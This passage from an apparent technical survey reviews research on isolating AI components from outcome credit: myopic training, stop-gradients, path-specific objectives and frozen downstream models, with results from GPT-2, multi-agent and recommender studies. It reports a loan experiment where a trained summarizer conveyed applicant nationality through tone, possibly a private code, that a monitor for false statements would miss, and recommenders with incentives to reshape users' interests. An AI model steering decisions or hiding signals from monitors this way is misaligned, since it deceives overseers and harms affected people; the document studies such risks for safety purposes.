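| Generator | Ordinary retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
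|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5% | 54.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (used in training) | 50.6% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The searcher's gain over ordinary retrieval was 7.0 points with the generator it trained with, 7.6 with the smaller model and 7.8 with Claude. The gain didn't shrink with the other two generators, which suggests that the searcher hadn't learned to exploit peculiarities of the first. On medical questions, which were absent from the training data, s3 also had the best average.

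Swapping B for a different model is a useful test for steering, but it can miss tricks that work on many models, such as the use of tone, which most language models probably respond to in similar ways. The searcher also had fewer opportunities to steer than a report writer, because it could choose documents but not write them, and the answers were simple facts that a program or another model could check.

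### When a frozen decision maker supplies the approval

The loan experiment with MONA, the approval-based method described earlier, shows frozen-downstream scoring failing in a setting much like the report writer's. The attribute that the model's summaries were supposed to omit was the applicant's nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on finances alone, and was right 70% of the time, could average at most

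$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

In the version that worked, another language model rated the summary without seeing any decision. Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing this rating by giving each summary to a frozen decision maker, checking its decision and using the resulting reward as approval. The summarizing step still got no credit for the trained model's own later decision.

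The model quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen decision maker responded to the tone. Changing only the nationality in an application again changed the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that this form of approval removes the model's incentive to coordinate with its future self but not with the frozen model.

The tone can be subtle, as an example from the ordinarily trained model shows. Two applications described a teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, and differed only in nationality. The summary for the Welsh applicant, whom the biased data favored, described these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for the English applicant described them as leaving "very little disposable income". Both summaries gave the figures correctly and neither mentioned nationality, so a monitor looking for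 false statements or mentions of nationality would have found nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues also used a frozen decision maker to study what ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model. They gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and compared the two models' decisions. Early in training, the frozen copy earned nearly as much reward as the trained model, so the summaries were exploiting the original model's existing reactions to tone. Later, the trained model earned much more. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the summaries contained a code that the trained model's decision step had learned to read and the frozen copy hadn't.

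The size of the gap doesn't prove this by itself. The MONA model had a similar gap even though its summaries stayed neutral, because its decision step had learned to make better decisions from neutral information. Still, the early result shows fairly clearly that A can exploit habits B already has, even though freezing B can stop the two from developing a private code together.

### Control incentives

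Fixed-output scoring generalizes to any part of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to its goal. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a part *delicate* when it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include a person's political beliefs and the code that calculates the agent's reward. For the report writer, the delicate part is B's decision.

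They use a precise definition of a control incentive. Let $U$ be the agent's total score and $o$ what it observes before acting. Write $U_{X_a}$ for the score if the variable $X$ alone behaved as though the agent had taken action $a$. The agent has a control incentive over $X$ if, for every best policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

for some action $a$. With B's weights fixed, A's best report is the slanted one, with a total of 1.8. If B's decision alone were the one that follows the plain report, the total would drop to 1.4. So A has a control incentive over B's decision. Under fixed-output scoring, the real decision doesn't enter the score, and changing it changes nothing.

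Developers can often check for a control incentive over B's decision without any numbers, by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The incentive can exist only if the diagram has a path from the report through the decision to the score, regardless of the size of the rewards.

When developers remove the path, they may also remove some harmless influence. A clearer report that helps B decide well follows the same arrows in the diagram as a slanted one, so the two can't be distinguished there.

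### Cutting one path out of the score

A path-specific objective leaves the world as it is and removes the path from the calculation of the score. For action $a$, the agent's score becomes

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the reward the agent would get by taking action $a$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, if the delicate variable $Z$ took the values it would have had after a default action $\bar a$. For the report writer, $a$ is the new report, $\bar a$ is the baseline report and $Z_{\bar a}$ is B's decision on the baseline report.

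Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to choose the values of $Z$. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the developers trust. For the report writer, the developers could run B on a report by a careful human author. If they can't simulate the system well enough, they can use a rule for how the delicate variable normally changes, such as the share of similar projects that B usually approves. The simplest choice is to keep the variable at its current value, which works if it changes little over time.

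However the fixed values are chosen, they must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the careful author reads A's draft before writing the baseline report, A can influence B's baseline decision through the author, and the control incentive returns. Using the values that actually result from the agent's behavior gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

The baseline also affects what the agent's output means. In the earlier forecasting example, a forecast $p$ led to a probability of failure of $0.2 + 0.6p$. Suppose the baseline report forecasts a 30% risk, which leads to a 38% probability of failure. Fixed-output scoring teaches A to forecast 38%, but once B reads that forecast, the real probability becomes 42.8%. A has correctly predicted what would have happened if B had read the baseline report, and users who take the forecast as a prediction about the real project will be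 misled. In the same example, training with a stop-gradient ended at a forecast of 50%, which matched the real probability.

#### The person on the path

The paper shows how the objective changes behavior with a small example in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route always works but earns only 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the path.

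An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, for 10 points. If a path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed, a push is scored as if the path were still blocked. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way for 1 point.

A penalty for pushing would also have worked here, but the path-specific method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the right penalty. To compare the agents, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied an 11-point penalty for pushing after training. The ordinary agent's score fell to −1, while the path-specific agent kept its 1 point.

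The agent still responds to changes that it didn't seek, so it takes the short path if the person is already in the river. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then took the short path and earned 1.43 points on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for pushing.

They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, and it often would be for a report writer, since A could adapt its report to a decision that B has already made. But while the objective removes the agent's incentive to use the person, it gives the agent no reason to prevent such accidents or to help the person out of the river.

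#### A recommender that shouldn't change its users

The larger experiment used a simulated recommendation service from an earlier study by Krueger and colleagues. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks chose which articles to show and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked visited more often, and all users became more interested in the types of article they saw. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst-scoring ones.

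This creates an incentive to make users more predictable. A network that narrows its users' interests gets more clicks later and is more likely to survive the next selection. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated the users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, since it seems fair for a service to win loyalty with good recommendations. They changed the selection score to assume baseline interests instead of the interests the network had helped create.

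Each method ran 100 times. All three baselines reduced the change in users' interests, and the simulated policy reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy and the change in loyalty stayed about the same. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. So in this simulation the method could remove one route to a higher score and leave another intact, which a purely local objective couldn't have done.

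Users' interests still changed considerably. In this simulation, seeing an article makes users more interested in that type of article, so even random recommendations shifted their interests. An accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues had tried to weaken the incentive by moving recommenders between groups of users. In this simulation, moving them slowed the change at first but later sped it up, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

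### Effects that experiments can't measure

To score a report this way, the developers need to know what would have happened with A's report but with the decision B would have made from the baseline report. This is fairly easy when nothing happens between the report and the decision. They can run B on the baseline report, carry out its decision and use A's report for everything else.

When an output's effects play out over several steps, its score usually becomes impossible to measure by experiment. Suppose a client reads A's report and becomes either confident or doubtful. B then meets the client and approves the project if the client is confident. The project succeeds only if B approves it and the client is confident while working on it. A should get credit for the client's work but not for B's approval. The score therefore depends on how confident the client is after reading A's report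 and how confident *the same client* would have been after reading the baseline report instead.

Suppose half of all clients become confident after reading A's report, and half after reading the baseline report. If the same clients respond to both, A's average score is 0.5. If A's report convinces exactly the clients whom the baseline report wouldn't, the average is 0. Experiments can measure both percentages but not how much the two groups overlap, because a client who has read one report can't then read the other as if it were the first.

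Farquhar, Carey and Everitt draw on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that describes when this happens. It happens when a variable that the action affects, such as the client's confidence, influences the score along one path that counts and another that doesn't. The calculation then requires the variable to have two values at once. Such variables are common in realistic systems that run for more than one step.

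Developers can get both values from a simulation by running the same simulated client twice with the same random numbers. The answer is only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about how individual clients react. Developers can't replay a real client, but if everything between the report and the outcome consists of recorded messages between language models, they can replay the system much as C3 does.

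As long as the baseline values don't depend on A's report, A gains nothing by influencing B, even if those values are estimated inaccurately. But with inaccurate values, A learns to write reports for circumstances that would never have occurred, so the main harm is likely to be worse reports.

### Influence that nobody rewarded

Removing the incentive to influence something makes a system safe only if influence without an incentive is harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate variable *stable* if such influence is harmless. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it. The simulated users' interests weren't stable, since any recommendation could change them.

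Accidental influence can also be systematic. The articles a user finds most interesting might happen to be the ones that would radicalize them. A recommender trained only to predict users' interests would then radicalize people as reliably as one with an incentive to do so.

The same can happen with an honest report writer. Suppose B postpones repairs whenever a report contains caveats, and A includes caveats because they are true. Urgent repairs then go undone even though A has no incentive to influence B's decision. B's real decision doesn't affect A's score, so fixed-output scoring can't correct this by changing A. The developers would have to change B, which they can still train on the outcome.

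Nobody has a general method for proving that a variable is stable. A single harmful example shows that it isn't, but finding none may only mean that the search missed one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think stability is a more reasonable assumption for systems that developers can seal off, such as the code that calculates a reward, and for systems that already withstand pressure from many directions. They suggest political preferences as a possible example of the second kind. A language model that acts as B fits neither description well, since it has to read whatever A writes and, in the loan experiment, responded to small changes in tone.

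A partial answer is to check behavior as well as incentives. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) studied both approaches in two simple games. The first used path-specific objectives to remove the paths through which deception was rewarded. The second used a shield, which monitors an agent's policy and substitutes a safe action when the policy fails a safety test. A shield can block harmful influence that no incentive produced, but developers must be able to specify which influence is harmful, and path-specific objectives were meant for cases where they can't.

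## How much capability isolation costs

Isolation withholds part of the training signal for the whole system, so an isolated system may end up less capable than a jointly trained one. Wu and colleagues call the difference the *myopia gap*. In a myopic system, as they define it, each component does as well as it can on its own loss, given the components before it. For the report writer, A, and the decision maker, B, this means

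$$\tilde\theta_A \in \arg\min_{\theta_A} L_A(\theta_A), \qquad \tilde\theta_B \in \arg\min_{\theta_B} L_B(\tilde\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The myopia gap is the total loss of the best such system minus the lowest total loss that any choice of weights can reach:

$$L_A(\tilde\theta_A) + L_B(\tilde\theta_A,\tilde\theta_B) \;-\; \min_{\theta_A,\,\theta_B}\big[L_A(\theta_A) + L_B(\theta_A,\theta_B)\big]$$

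In the earlier numerical example, where A's report should be 1 and B's output $wa$ should be 4, the gap is zero if B can raise $w$ to 4. If $w$ can't exceed 3, joint training ends with a total loss of 0.10 (0.09 for A and 0.01 for B), and isolated training ends with a total loss of 1, all of it B's, so the gap is 0.90. Isolation improves A's loss by 0.09, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia bonus, and worsens B's by 0.99, which they call the myopia malus. The gap is the malus minus the bonus, so it can be small even when both are large.

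The whole gap in this example comes from exaggeration, which the developers wanted to prevent, so a myopia gap isn't purely a loss of useful capability. Likewise, ordinary training produced more correct decisions in the loan experiment because the summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality.

Wu and colleagues describe two situations. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help a component with its own task are also the ones that later components need, so the gap is close to zero. Under pre-caching, a component does work that is useful only to other components, so the gap is large if they can't easily do that work themselves.

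The definition can understate the cost of isolation because it calculates the gap from the best myopic solution. If two reports are equally accurate but only one mentions the deadline that B needs, both count as myopic solutions, and the gap is calculated from the one that mentions the deadline. But isolated training gives A no reason to choose that report. Gaps measured by training real models include any loss from A happening to choose the other one.

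### Blocking credit between positions in a transformer

Wu and colleagues measured the gap inside single language models, where they could remove credit while changing almost nothing else. They treated each position in a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a component. Later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones through attention, and in ordinary training the losses at later positions also change how the model computes those states. Myopic training removes this credit with a stop-gradient on the earlier states, which later positions can still read.

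The first task required preparation by design. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. Usually the switch tells it to output $x_n$. With probability $p$, it must instead output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

which depends on the ten previous numbers. An efficient model computes $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$ in its first layer, where the value is useless for the current output, and stores it. A later position then only has to add up ten stored values in the second layer. If the earlier positions haven't prepared anything, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once.

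The table gives the error of two-layer transformers, divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned to store values that later positions might need. Wu and colleagues could read each position's own sine from its hidden state after the first layer, even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the stored values are never used. The myopic models did little better than answering zero every time, and at $p = 1$ they did no better.

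The result was very different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

| GPT-2 version | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

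Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 here, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit. The remaining gap of 0.12 means that it typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model did. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and fell behind as the passage got longer.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model that read its past hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. It could use anything the ordinary model had computed for later tokens, while being trained only to predict the next one. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model's, so ordinary GPT-2 loses very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. Both results favor the breadcrumbs hypothesis. To predict the next word, a model has to work out the topic and the grammar of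 the sentence, and later positions need much the same information.

The myopic model did worse on harder multiplication problems. Both versions of GPT-2 learned to multiply two four-digit numbers perfectly, but when the second number had eight digits, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. Padding numbers with zeros gives a model extra positions at which to compute. When two five-digit numbers were padded to ten digits, the ordinary model reached 99%, while the myopic model dropped to 5%, from 39% without padding. Training did not reward the myopic model for using the extra positions, and it had to find the relevant digits in a longer sequence.

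When Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap on ordinary text also grew with each step in size from 70 million upward. The models started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training, because the dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The measured gap may therefore be too small if some preparation survived the switch to myopic training, or too large for the larger models if the switch disrupted them more.

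#### A larger gap in a smaller model

The study dates from April 2024, and its largest model is tiny by 2026 standards. A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), confirms the basic finding but makes the role of scale less clear. Its very small transformers, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times GPT-2's, although the models were smaller and the text was easier.

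Part of the difference may come from where each team cut the gradient. A position reads an earlier one through keys and values, which the model computes from the earlier hidden state using two sets of weights. Wu and colleagues put the stop-gradient before those weights, so the later loss could still train what they extract from a given state. Rofin and colleagues put it after the weights, so the later loss couldn't train them. In the report-writer example, B can learn how to read A's reports with the first cut but not with the second. Knowledge insulation in robots uses the stricter cut and didn't perform worse for it, but its upstream component had a local objective that covered nearly the same task.

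Rofin and colleagues also found a task that their myopic models couldn't learn. The model receives a run of random tokens and must then repeat whichever tokens most often followed the letter A. To do this, it has to mark every token that comes after an A and later count the marked ones. Marking a token doesn't help predict the next random one, so without credit from later positions, the model never learns to do it. But the myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones.

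Another finding by Rofin and colleagues suggests that these experiments understate what separate components would lose. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position is also computed at positions where it is useful only to others. They call this circuit sharing. In their toy tasks, features that didn't help predict the next token were weakest in models that had neither circuit sharing nor credit from later positions. A report writer and a decision maker with separate weights would also lack circuit sharing.

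### Planning ahead in larger models

Training a large model a second time to measure its myopia gap would be very expensive. Most work since 2024 has instead looked for signs that existing models prepare for later tokens. This evidence is indirect, because a model that prepares for later tokens might perform almost as well if training prevented it from doing so.

A hidden state can contain information about later tokens just because that information also helps predict the next one. Rofin and colleagues examined Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and identified the features that mattered much more for later tokens than for the next one. Many of them concerned code or other formal structure. But a simple predictor of upcoming tokens relied on these features less than on others, which suggests that much of what looks like foresight is a by-product of predicting the next token.

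*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word that causes it to produce that word later and also shapes the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

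This is planning only one word ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found longer planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a poem's first line ended with "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line and built the line to fit. Hanna and Ameisen found little of this in Qwen-3. When they altered features at the end of the first line to change the rhyme, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit it no better than they had without the change.

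*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyming in three model families. Information about the coming rhyme was easier to find at the line break in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two models kept attending to the rhyming word itself, which was still in the context, so they didn't need a plan at the line break.

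A large enough model can therefore plan, but it won't necessarily do so. Planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured the overlap between a model's computation before the first generated token and its state at later tokens. The overlap faded quickly for text generated from a simple grammar, but stayed high or increased when the task was to find a path through a network, where an early wrong turn can't be undone.

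These results all concern models that learned mainly by predicting existing text. Hanna and Ameisen point out that such training reduces the pressure to plan, because the correct earlier words are always supplied. A model that wrongly predicts "a" in training is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from the words it chose earlier. If they are right, the gap could be considerably larger for today's agents, which get a great deal of reinforcement learning, than the results on ordinary text suggest.

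### Training blocks of layers separately

Isolation between groups of layers, usually called blocks, has a longer history. Ordinary backpropagation stores intermediate values for every layer, and training one block at a time saves much of that memory. By 2020, Belilovsky and colleagues had used this approach to train image classifiers that were competitive with those trained end to end. Wang and colleagues (2021) explained that a block that learns only to classify images may discard information that later blocks need. In the same year, Laskin and colleagues found that small language models trained with local updates reached a higher loss than ordinary ones trained on the same number of examples.

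A poor local objective can greatly reduce accuracy. The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, gives each layer its own contrastive objective. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) tested it on an image benchmark with 100 categories, where it classified 7.85% of images correctly, compared with 60.25% for end-to-end training.

Their own method reached 59.30% with three isolated blocks. Each block receives the image and a noisy version of the correct answer, and learns to recover the answer. One block handles very noisy versions, another moderately noisy ones, and so on. In use, the system starts from pure noise and the blocks clean it up in turn. Because the noisy answers come from the training data, no block needs another's output during training, and memory use falls roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

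The method also worked for generating images and text. On ImageNet, a large image collection, three blocks achieved an FID of 10.63, compared with 12.09 for end-to-end training (lower is better). In separate runs, two blocks scored 9.90, four scored 11.90, and six scored 14.43, which was worse than end-to-end training. Language models with four blocks produced text that resembled human text more closely than ordinary models did on one dataset, and about equally closely on another. Shing and colleagues don't know why a moderate number of blocks sometimes helps, but suspect that specializing in one range of noise makes each block's task easier.

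These results are limited evidence about a report writer, because every block is trained on a version of the complete task, with the correct final answer as its target. A report writer's task differs from the decision maker's, so its developers have to find another objective.

#### Predicting text from isolated blocks

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues measured the cost for standard language models in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They split models with 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks, with stop-gradients between them. Each block before the last got its local loss from a temporary output network, or head, that predicted the next token from the block's hidden states. The final block used the model's normal output. The table shows how much each design increased the loss over end-to-end training, which reached 2.771 for the smaller model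 and 2.418 for the larger one.

| Local objective | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, simple head | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Next token, transformer head | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Same, but first block also predicts the token after next | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap in every case. With next-token objectives, the first block alone predicted almost as well as the full model. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, in which each block behaves as if it were the last and does little to produce useful input for the next.

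Training the first block to predict two tokens reduced the problem. This objective doesn't use anything from the later blocks, but it rewards the first block for keeping information that they are likely to need. Giving every intermediate block the same objective made the result worse than not using it at all, probably because blocks near the end have too few layers after them to benefit.

In another attempt to reward foresight, Moon and colleagues added a contrastive objective, in which a block has to tell the true continuation from false ones. The blocks could do this by recording their position in the text and which document it came from, without learning much about what came next. For the smaller model with two blocks, the gap rose to 0.154, compared with 0.028 for the transformer head alone. A component can thus game its local objective without influencing another component.

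With four blocks, the larger model needed 14.5 to 15.8 GiB of memory per processor instead of 29.2. However, the temporary heads added 39% to the training computation when they were transformers, and 48% with the two-token objective. The table compares models trained on the same amount of text, so the gap would be wider if the end-to-end model used that extra computation to train for longer.

The four-block gaps shrank between 125 million and 400 million parameters, while two of the three two-block gaps grew slightly. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Each result comes from a single run, but repeated runs differ by only about 0.0025, which is small enough to trust most of the differences in the table.

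### Joint and partial training in teams of language models

Teams of language models resemble the report writer and decision maker much more closely. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the largest difference between training agents separately and training them together. On a path-planning task, agents trained alone and then combined solved 16% of the problems, while agents trained together solved 96%. Swapping the roles of the jointly trained agents cut the score to 6%, so each had become specialized for its own role.

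It would be a mistake to read the 80-point difference as the price of isolation. An agent trained alone never sees a partner's messages, and it has to deal with them for the first time when the team is assembled. Isolation as described here would let the agents train in the same conversations and remove only the credit. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this easily, because they reward agent $i$ with

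$$r_i = \alpha\, r_{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}}$$

In their coding team, for example, the agent that writes tests earns a local reward when a correct reference program passes them. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and didn't tune it. Setting it to zero would have removed the team reward but kept the shared conversations.

Jointly trained teams also solved 96% to 99.5% of problems on long planning tasks in general, compared with 14% to 47% for a single trained agent. The gains were much smaller on coding (about 4 to 8 percentage points on average) and mathematics (9 to 18 points), perhaps because a single capable agent can do most of that work alone.

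*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) offers a closer comparison. In its system, a main agent plans the research and a sub-agent uses the tools. Starting from the same checkpoint in each case, training both agents together produced the highest reward, training the main agent with the sub-agent frozen came second, and using a single agent for everything came last. The frozen sub-agent still worked with the main agent, so the gap between the top two comes from training the sub-agent at all. The study doesn't show what a sub-agent would gain from a good objective of its own. The ranking is also based on rewards during training.

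*Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a system of two small agents that use tools, replacing both jointly trained agents with untrained ones lowered performance by 3.6 points. The untrained pair still did better than the strongest single model, so dividing the work helped even without joint training, which added a moderate further gain.

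Sometimes joint training adds nothing measurable. Ben-Gal and Tong trained three agents and a router that chooses between them, using several ways of assigning credit. With the agents frozen and only the router trained, the system answered 59.3% of 1,319 questions correctly on average. None of the trained teams beat this by more than the normal variation between runs. The best frozen agent scored 61.3% on its own, so cooperation had little to add in this setting.

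#### Where isolation helps

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the cheapest and most common arrangement is to train the orchestrator and freeze the sub-agents. This also avoids the instability of training all the agents at once, when each has to adapt to partners that keep changing. Moonshot gave the same reason for freezing the sub-agents of Kimi K2.5.

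*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained only an orchestrator and treated the agents it directs as part of the environment. The orchestrator beat the strongest competing methods by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks, and it also worked with agents it hadn't encountered in training. This flexibility may be an advantage of partial training, since jointly trained agents could come to depend on each other's particular behavior. But the study compares methods of orchestration, so it doesn't measure how much more the system would have gained from training the other agents too.

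Search systems provide the strongest case for leaving a component frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), concludes that training a search tool around a frozen agent can be as accurate as training the agent itself, with far fewer examples. The searcher s3 is an example, although only the frozen generator it was trained with was isolated. The survey warns that these comparisons come from separate studies, which may differ in other ways.

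Whether cutting a gradient helps can depend on the details of the task. *MA-JEPA* (2026) trained agents for battles in StarCraft. Each agent's internal features could receive gradients from predictions of the team's next state and from predictions of outcomes such as rewards and survival. On one map, blocking the outcome gradients improved the results and blocking the state gradients made them worse. On another map, blocking the state gradients improved the results, while blocking the outcome gradients made them worse and much more variable between runs. Keeping both gave reasonable results on each map but not the best on either.

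### What predicts the cost

How much capability isolation sacrifices seems to depend mostly on how much coordination the task needs. Isolation reduced GPT-2's performance only slightly on ordinary text, where each position's own task already requires most of what later positions need. It reduced performance greatly when one position had to prepare something that no later position could compute in time. This suggests that making the downstream component more capable could help. In the sine task, the myopic model failed because one layer couldn't compute ten sines, and a model with a larger second layer might have managed. Similarly, a decision maker with access to the original case file could look up a deadline that the report left out. That would take more computation and lose some of the benefit of having a separate report writer.

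Developers have more control over the local objective. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, the best local design closed between a third and two thirds of the gap left by the simplest one, without any gradient crossing between blocks. The concept bottleneck models lost nothing on x-rays, where the experts' labels captured what the second component needed, but lost about four percentage points on birds. An objective can also hurt performance by being hard to learn from, as when Heath's learned overseer produced an agent that played as intended only 11.9% of the time. To design a good local objective, developers usually have to know in advance what will be useful to the downstream component, knowledge that joint training would otherwise supply.

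The evidence on scale is weaker and mixed. The Pythia results and the studies of rhyme suggest that larger models lose more when they can't prepare for later steps. But larger models may also do more of the missing work themselves, and the four-block gaps in Moon and colleagues' experiment were smaller for larger models. Extrapolating from models with a few billion parameters or fewer to the leading models of 2026 would be guesswork.

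The most useful experiment for making these estimates more reliable would be to train the same team of language models twice in the same conversations, once with a shared reward and once with only local rewards, using the same amount of computation each time. Zhao and colleagues' reward formula already allows for this. Another useful experiment would be to repeat the myopic transformer experiment with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where preparation is likely to matter more than it does for predicting text.

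It would also help to know how much of the performance gap comes from lost cooperation and how much from prevented steering. Farquhar and colleagues could separate the two in the loan experiment because they had built the data and knew how well a model could do without the forbidden attribute. For most real tasks, nobody knows the best score that honest reports would allow. A developer who sees performance drop by five points after isolating a report writer can't tell from the score alone how many of those points came from clear, useful reports and how many came from reports that pushed the decision maker toward whatever scored well.

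## How outcome credit returns through training and selection

Developers will want to recover any performance they lose to isolation, but many ordinary ways of improving a system also reintroduce credit for its outcomes. A stop-gradient or a mask blocks only one training signal. System outcomes can still influence the report writer, A, through weights it shares with the decision maker, B, or through a local objective that developers have fitted to outcomes. They can also influence A through developers' choices about which version of A to keep and what data and instructions to give it.

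### Weights that serve two roles

Suppose one language model plays both A and B, and the developers use the masked objective, so that the final reward $R$ multiplies only B's tokens. If $y$ is B's decision, an update with step size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of a report $x$ by about

$$\eta R\;\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If A and B are separate models, no weight appears in both gradients and the product is zero. In a shared model it is positive whenever the same changes to the weights make both texts more likely. For example, if hesitant decisions score badly, training makes hesitant wording rarer in B's decisions. The same weights probably help to produce caveats in A's reports, so those may become rarer too.

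This spillover is cruder than cross-component credit, because it doesn't depend on whether the report influenced the decision. It can also be small. In the MONA loan experiment, the summaries stayed neutral even though one model performed both steps.

In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) work out when training can change one component without changing another. The components must start out independent, which in practice means that they share no weights, and their training signals must be independent as well. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the record of a run, $\mathbf{f}$ for the components before the update, and $\delta_t$ for the signal from step $t$. The condition on the signals is

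$$I(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T \mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{f}) = 0$$

up to a constant. Here $I$ measures how much knowing some of the signals would help someone describe the others, if that person already had the record and the old components. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, but developers can check the condition before training by drawing the steps of the training program as a diagram. The signals must have no common cause apart from $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{f}$.

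Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE fail this test if each possible action counts as a component. The actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so the same normalizing sum enters every signal. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because several decisions receive the same sum. Methods that look one step ahead pass if the run contains no loop.

Chang and colleagues compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, with a modular method that passes the test, using tasks that required two or three decisions. After training, they altered each task so that only one decision had to change. The modular method adapted faster in all nine cases, and in one it was 13.9 times as fast. Giving PPO a separate network for each action didn't close the gap. In another experiment, agents learned one task, then a second, then returned to the first. The modular method relearned the first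 task more than ten times as fast as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did about as well as the modular method, so shared weights seem to have caused most of ordinary PPO's delay in relearning.

But meeting the condition doesn't isolate A from outcomes. The one-step methods train each component toward its own reward plus the expected value of the best next action. With the rewards from the earlier example, A's targets are 1.8 for the slanted report and 1.5 for the plain one, so A learns to write the slanted report. Independent signals let developers change A without disturbing B, but to isolate A, they also have to keep B's expected reward out of A's signal.

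### Confining what a shared model learns

Developers who need one model for several roles can confine some of what it learns to one part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by choosing, for each training example, which parts the example may update. They replace a layer's output $h$ with

$$m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

where the mask $m$ has an entry for each unit in the layer. The gradient passes only through units whose entry is 1, while the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

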